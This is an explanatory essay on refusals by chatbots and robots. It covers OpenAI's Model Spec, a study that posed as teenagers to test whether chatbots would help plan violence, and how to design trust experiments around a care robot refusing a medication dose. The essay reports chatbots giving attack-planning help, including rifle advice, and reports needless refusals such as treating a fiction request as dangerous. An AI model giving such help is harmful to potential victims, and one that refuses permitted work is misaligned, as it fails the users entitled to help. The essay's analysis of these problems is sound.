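OpenAI also publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. In the February 2025 version, OpenAI said it intended to list every reason its models should refuse, and endorsed the freedom to explore, debate and create "without arbitrary restrictions". Users can check a refusal against the published reasons. If a model declines to write about aliens and religion and none of the reasons applies, the user can say that the model made a mistake.

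*Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed over 1,000 people around the world about OpenAI's Model Spec. They largely agreed with it, and OpenAI made changes based on some of the disagreements. Such a survey includes people who would never post a complaint, but it is easier to approve of a rule in a survey than to accept it when it blocks your own request.

The policy has become more permissive in some ways but stricter for teenagers. Mint's *New OpenAI model spec puts teen protection ahead of helpfulness* describes how, in December 2025, OpenAI put the safety of users aged 13 to 17 above every other goal, including helpfulness. A request that is answered for an adult may therefore be refused for a teenager, and mistaking an adult for a teenager becomes a new source of over-refusal.

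On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness comes first, and OpenAI says it means understanding what people intend and value rather than following their words literally. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the company removed most of its detailed instructions on style because the right style depends on the user's language, culture and preferences.

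The passages most relevant to refusals are about paternalism. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes a warning that a model undermines a person's agency when it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should point out what the user may have overlooked, such as that they might regret sending an angry email, but let them decide. If it is unsure what they want, it should ask or suggest a safer alternative.

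Another case closely resembles the robot that will not fetch a beer for an alcoholic. A user tells the model not to let them order sweets on impulse and later asks for a lava cake. Under the Spec, the model should remind the user of the earlier instruction, then place the order if the user explicitly overrides it. The commentator would like people to be able to bind themselves more firmly, at least by making the rule inconvenient to undo. That seems a fair objection, because a rule the user can cancel with one sentence does little to curb an impulse, and a refusal the user asked for in advance is much less paternalistic than one the developer imposed.

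It is too early to tell whether users will notice any of this. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admits its current models do not yet fully follow the new Spec.

### Criticism for refusing too little

While some users were complaining about lectures, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, were testing whether chatbots would help plan violence. In November and December 2025, their researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland and talked to ten popular chatbots. The Indian Express' *From school maps to metal shrapnel* describes 18 scenarios, including school shootings, bombings and assassinations. The researchers feigned distress and asked about past attacks, then about targets and weapons.

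Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Bug's *AI ne potiče nasilje, ali ga ni ne sprječava* gives the individual rates. Perplexity helped every time, and Meta AI, DeepSeek, Copilot, Gemini, Character.AI and Replika helped between 79 and 97 per cent of the time. ChatGPT helped in 61 per cent of cases and refused in 38 per cent. Snapchat's My AI and Claude each helped in 31 per cent of cases, while My AI refused in 54 per cent and Claude in 68 per cent. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, only Claude consistently discouraged the attacks, in 76 per cent of its responses.

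TAG24's *Happy (and safe) shooting!* takes its title from how DeepSeek ended its advice on choosing a rifle. In the article, Imran Ahmed, who heads the Center for Countering Digital Hate, says the requests should have met with "an immediate and total refusal". Meta replied that it had acted immediately to fix the problem.

Gizmodo called the findings eyebrow-raising but noted that they seemed limited in scope and statistical rigour. The researchers counted some partial guidance as help, so a general answer that users like, and that OpenAI's training might reward, could count as a failure. The stricter standard is right for a boy who has just hinted at an attack on his school, because even a campus map may be too much help. The map is harmless in most conversations, so an assistant has to remember the earlier hints to recognise the danger.

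This test cannot measure over-refusal because all its scenarios were dangerous. An assistant that refused every message would have scored perfectly on it but lost nearly all its votes on Chatbot Arena. Judgments of Claude also depend heavily on the requests. Ahmed praised it for recognising danger, but a few months after the test a novelist complained that it had treated a story about aliens as dangerous. Both could be right, since the models and requests were different.

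Public pressure for more refusals has grown since then. In October 2026, CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported that three in five models had failed a safety test by Tech Against Terrorism. In November, CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* reported similar failures by the four most-used platforms in a test by government investigators. In December, state and local prosecutors asked AI companies for stronger safeguards against the planning of gun violence, according to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence*.

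OpenAI also faces legal consequences. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's alleged role in an April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. No court has decided whether the chatbot influenced the attack. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, the family of an injured girl took legal action against OpenAI because it had not told the police about the attacker's activity on ChatGPT. OpenAI had banned the account eight months before the shooting, and said it had seen no sign of an imminent attack. That case concerns what a company should do after it bans a user, which better-worded refusals would not resolve.

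Developers face more pressure to prevent harmful assistance than to prevent needless refusals. A developer whose assistant helps an attacker may face prosecutors and grieving families, while one whose assistant refuses to rename a file faces jokes on Reddit and perhaps a cancelled subscription. A cautious company will probably accept many needless refusals to avoid one disaster. Whether that is reasonable depends partly on how many harmless requests it blocks for each dangerous one it stops, which can't be determined from user votes or public complaints.

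## Testing a refusal before people depend on it

Designers get votes and complaints only after people start using a machine. To find out earlier whether a refusal works, they have to test it, and the design of the test can determine the result.

In a hypothetical case, a home-care robot gives Ruth, who is 82, one heart tablet every morning at eight. At nine her son Martin arrives and, not knowing that she has had it, tells the robot to give her the tablet. A second dose would be dangerous. The robot replies, "I can't give Ruth another tablet. She took today's at eight." The designer wants Martin to understand why the robot refused, to avoid giving Ruth a tablet himself, and to still trust the robot with tomorrow's dose.

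### What to compare the refusal with

In an invented example, people rate their trust in this robot at 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7. Whether that is good depends on which other robot the designer tests for comparison.

| What the other robot does | Its rating | How the refusal looks |
|---|---|---|
| Gives Ruth the second tablet | 2.5 | 2.0 points better |
| Refuses, and offers to ring the pharmacist | 5.3 | 0.8 points worse |
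| Gives Ruth a tablet that is due | 6.0 | 1.5 points worse |

Real experiments differ in the same way. In the vignettes on unsafe orders, refusals scored more than three points higher than dangerous obedience, while in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot's flat refusals scored lower than full answers by about the same margin.

Comparing a refusal with harmful obedience shows whether people want the robot to refuse at all. The designer here already knows that it must, so that result would be reassuring but not very useful. Comparing two refusals helps the designer choose the wording. Comparing a refusal with help the robot should have given shows how much harm a wrongful refusal would do. To test this, the designer could add a version in which Ruth's doctor has just doubled her dose, but the robot is still using the old schedule and refuses in exactly the same words.

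The designer must also decide whether each person sees one reply or several. Jackson and colleagues showed everyone all the replies as a point of reference, but seeing replies side by side can exaggerate a contrast that Martin would never notice. Their other method, a rating taken before the request, gives a point of reference without revealing the other replies. It works for likeability but not for harshness, since nobody can judge how harsh a refusal is before hearing it.

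### Who should judge it

Martin can say whether the reply made him feel foolish, Ruth whether she feels safe with the robot, and an onlooker whether the exchange seemed fair. Most experiments ask only onlookers, who are easy to recruit. These onlookers often know from the start that the robot is right, as in the warehouse study. People playing Martin should know only what he knows.

Judges also bring their own views about what the robot should do. Briggs and Wasylyshyn cite work by Malle and Phillips (2023) in which trust in a robot depended on whether its decision matched the judge's own moral position. Few people would want Ruth to have a double dose of heart medicine. But if she were in pain and asked for a second painkiller, the robot would have to choose between respecting her wishes and protecting her health, and judges would disagree. The designer should ask judges what the robot ought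 to do before showing them what it did. Otherwise the designer might not know whether a low rating meant that they disliked the wording or disagreed with the decision.

Blame and trust need separate questions, because people can blame a robot and still trust its judgment, as in *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement*. Ruth might blame the robot for leaving her in pain but still want it to manage her tablets.

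### One refusal or several weeks

A single scene shows how people respond to a first refusal, but Martin may hear many, and repeated refusals can reduce the benefit of giving a good reason. A longer test could run for three weeks, with one correct refusal and one mistaken one among the ordinary mornings. Half the families would get the mistaken refusal first, because an early error may affect how they respond to everything that follows.

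The designer would then measure trust several times. *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023) did this by having volunteers meet a small humanoid robot and fill in a questionnaire after each of five stages. When the robot violated their trust, their moral trust in it fell clearly, while the change in their trust in its performance could have been due to chance. A single measurement at the end would have missed the fall, because trust had risen again by then.

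### Ratings or behaviour

People may say they trust a robot and then not rely on it. *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) measured both trust and reliance with partners that people believed could recognise emotions. Participants relied on a robot partner slightly more often than on a human one (28 against 22 per cent) but gave it a lower trust rating during the task (3.30 against 3.66). On a longer trust questionnaire, the robot scored higher (3.87 against 3.31). With about 33 people per partner, each of these differences could be due to chance, but a designer who used only one of the measures could easily have reached a different conclusion about which partner did better.

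In Ruth's home, the behaviour that matters most is what Martin does with the tablets after the refusal.

| Situation | Martin gives no tablet | Martin gives one by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth has had her full dose | Ruth is safe | Ruth gets a double dose |
| The doctor has doubled the dose | Ruth misses a dose | Ruth gets the right dose |

Scoring the robot by how often Martin gives way would give a high score to one that is merely persuasive, such as one that sobs. A good refusal helps him act correctly in both rows, for instance by prompting him to look in the pill box or ring the surgery. The designer can test this safely with dummy tablets and an actor playing Ruth.

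### What the common scales measure

Robot researchers often use ready-made questionnaires, which make it easier to compare studies. These three measure quite different things:

| Scale | What people do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Godspeed | Place the robot between 24 pairs of opposite words, on five steps | unkind/kind, foolish/sensible |
| Trust Perception Scale for human-robot interaction | Say what percentage of the time a description will fit the robot, for 40 items or a short set of 14 | "dependable", "follow directions" |
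| Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust | Rate how well each of 20 short descriptions fits | reliable, competent, ethical, transparent and benevolent qualities |

Godspeed has separate parts for how humanlike, lively, likeable and intelligent the robot seems, and for how safe people feel. The likeability part has five pairs, such as unfriendly/friendly and awful/nice. None of them measures whether the robot was right, so a robot that cheerfully gave Ruth a second tablet could score well. In the safety part, two pairs run from tense to calm (anxious/relaxed and agitated/calm) but the third runs the other way (quiescent/surprised), so a researcher has to reverse it before averaging the three.

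The short Trust Perception Scale includes the items "follow directions" and "perform exactly as instructed", so a robot loses points for any refusal, even one that saves Ruth's life. Its items on giving feedback and appropriate information favour a robot that explains itself. In Briggs and Wasylyshyn's warehouse study, the refusing robot led by 1.00 step overall on this scale. Its lead would have been about 1.5 steps without the two obedience items, and about 0.6 without the two information items. The designer should therefore report the items separately as well as the total.

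Malle and Ullman (2023), in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, explain that they derived five qualities, two about performance and three about morals, by asking 92 people to sort 41 words about trust into groups of their own choosing. When people rate an actual robot, the five scores tend to rise and fall together, so five favourable results are not five independent successes. For repeated testing, Malle and Ullman recommend a ten-item version, because people who see the same 20 items every time start to answer mindlessly.

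Some people think that moral words do not apply to robots. Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?*, described a robot guiding someone out of a burning building and let participants mark any item as not applicable. Participants given the moral half of an earlier version of Malle and Ullman's scale marked 34 per cent of its items as not applicable to robots in general, compared with 7 per cent for the performance half. Almost half marked "principled" as not applicable. The proportions changed when the scenario was a humanoid robot playing a game. The questionnaire about Ruth's robot needs a "does not fit" option too, and the designer should report how many people chose it. If most did, the moral score reflects only the minority who thought the question made sense.

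For a new test, the Robotic Social Attributes Scale, which covers warmth, competence and discomfort, looks like a better choice than Godspeed. In the Human-Robot Interaction Scale Database, Saad, Roesler and colleagues (2026) rate questionnaires against 13 guidelines for development and testing. The Robotic Social Attributes Scale meets 85 per cent of them and Godspeed 23 per cent. Godspeed's advantage is that many older results use it, including the likeability ratings for Pepper's refusals. The Trust Perception Scale meets 31 per cent. The first version of Malle and Ullman's measure meets 62 per cent and the current version only 23 per cent, partly because much of the evidence for it is in a doctoral dissertation.

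### Reading a scale whose best score is in the middle

On a scale from 0 ("not harsh enough") to 100 ("too harsh"), the best score is 50, so a designer who chooses the refusal with the highest or lowest average will choose one that is too harsh or too soft.

Even an average of exactly 50 can mislead. If half the participants rate the robot's reply to Martin at 20 and the other half rate it at 80, the average is perfect although nobody thought the reply was right. A reply that everyone rates at 55 has a worse average but is better. The designer can instead average how far each person's rating is from 50, which gives 30 for the first reply and 5 for the second. The designer still needs the original ratings to see whether to soften the wording or make it firmer.

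### How many people to ask

Suppose the designer wants to know whether offering to ring the pharmacist raises trust by at least half a point on a seven-point scale. One group hears the plain refusal and another hears the refusal with the offer. The usual formula is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / difference)²

The standard deviation describes how widely people's answers spread. The 1.96 limits the risk of announcing a difference when there is none to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. With a standard deviation of 1.5:

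2 × 7.84 × (1.5 / 0.5)² ≈ 142

A standard deviation of 1.5 is realistic for ratings of a robot's refusals. When Mott and colleagues asked online participants to rate how appropriate and effective a robot's refusals were, the standard deviation for each wording was between 1.26 and 1.60.

The test therefore needs about 284 people, or 142 per group. Five of the 60 Navy volunteers in the warehouse study failed its attention checks, so the designer should recruit about 155 per group to allow for a similar failure rate. The number needed per group rises as the difference gets smaller, from 36 for a full point to 565 for a quarter of a point. Testing whether the offer helps relatives half a point more than it helps nurses would take about 1,130 people in four groups.

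If everyone rated both replies, about 71 people in total would be enough, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between each person's two ratings. This design needs far fewer people, but it brings back the problem of side-by-side contrast.

### From a written scene to a robot in the room

Few designers can test a robot in person with 284 people, so they need to know how well written scenes and videos can substitute for live trials. *Comparing human robot interaction scenarios using live and video based methods*, an early pilot study, found moderate to high agreement between people's opinions of a robot when it fetched an object in person and when it did so on video, but advised against replacing live trials.

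*Vid2Real HRI* (2024) showed 385 people videos of a four-legged robot that needed help getting through a door, then repeated two of the versions with 26 people who met the robot in person. The live results agreed with the online ones. But a live test with about 13 people per version can reliably detect only very large differences, of about 1.7 points or more on the scale used for Martin. The robot was also asking for help rather than refusing a command, and people may find it harder to imagine being refused.

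The best evidence on refusals comes from Riley's robot. Students who talked to it and people who watched ten-second clips online agreed on which reply was most appropriate but not on how harsh the blunt one was, though the robot's presence may not explain that difference. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026) describes the wider evidence as mixed, with some studies finding that only the size of an effect changes and others finding differences in kind.

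People watching a video also can't intervene. The same paper gives the example of someone who sees a robot pick up a stapler instead of a water bottle and stops it before it can correct itself. Martin might similarly reach for the pill box as soon as he hears "I can't" and never hear that Ruth has had her tablet, whereas a participant reading the reply always gets to the end. If people in a live trial often acted before hearing the reason, the designer should put it first: "Ruth took today's tablet at eight, so I can't give her another."

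Written scenes are therefore a cheap way to discard poor wordings. Videos filmed from Martin's point of view can narrow the choice further, especially if viewers also say whether they would have acted as he did, a question that *Vid2Real HRI* included. The two or three best replies should then be tested in a live trial with dummy tablets, and the one that does best there should be tried in a few homes where a nurse checks every dose.

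### Signs of a misleading test

Some warning signs are visible in a study's description, before anyone looks at the results:

- The robot is right every time. People cannot show whether they would notice a mistaken refusal.
- The replies differ in several ways at once. If one is longer, politer and more informative, nobody can tell which of these helped.
- Participants lose nothing when the robot refuses. Someone who does not need the tablet can easily admire the robot for withholding it.
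- The researchers treat "no significant difference" as proof that two replies are equally good. With 20 people per group, a test would miss a difference of a full point almost half the time.
- The test stops at the refusal. A reply with excellent ratings has still failed if Martin then opens the pill box and gives Ruth a second tablet.
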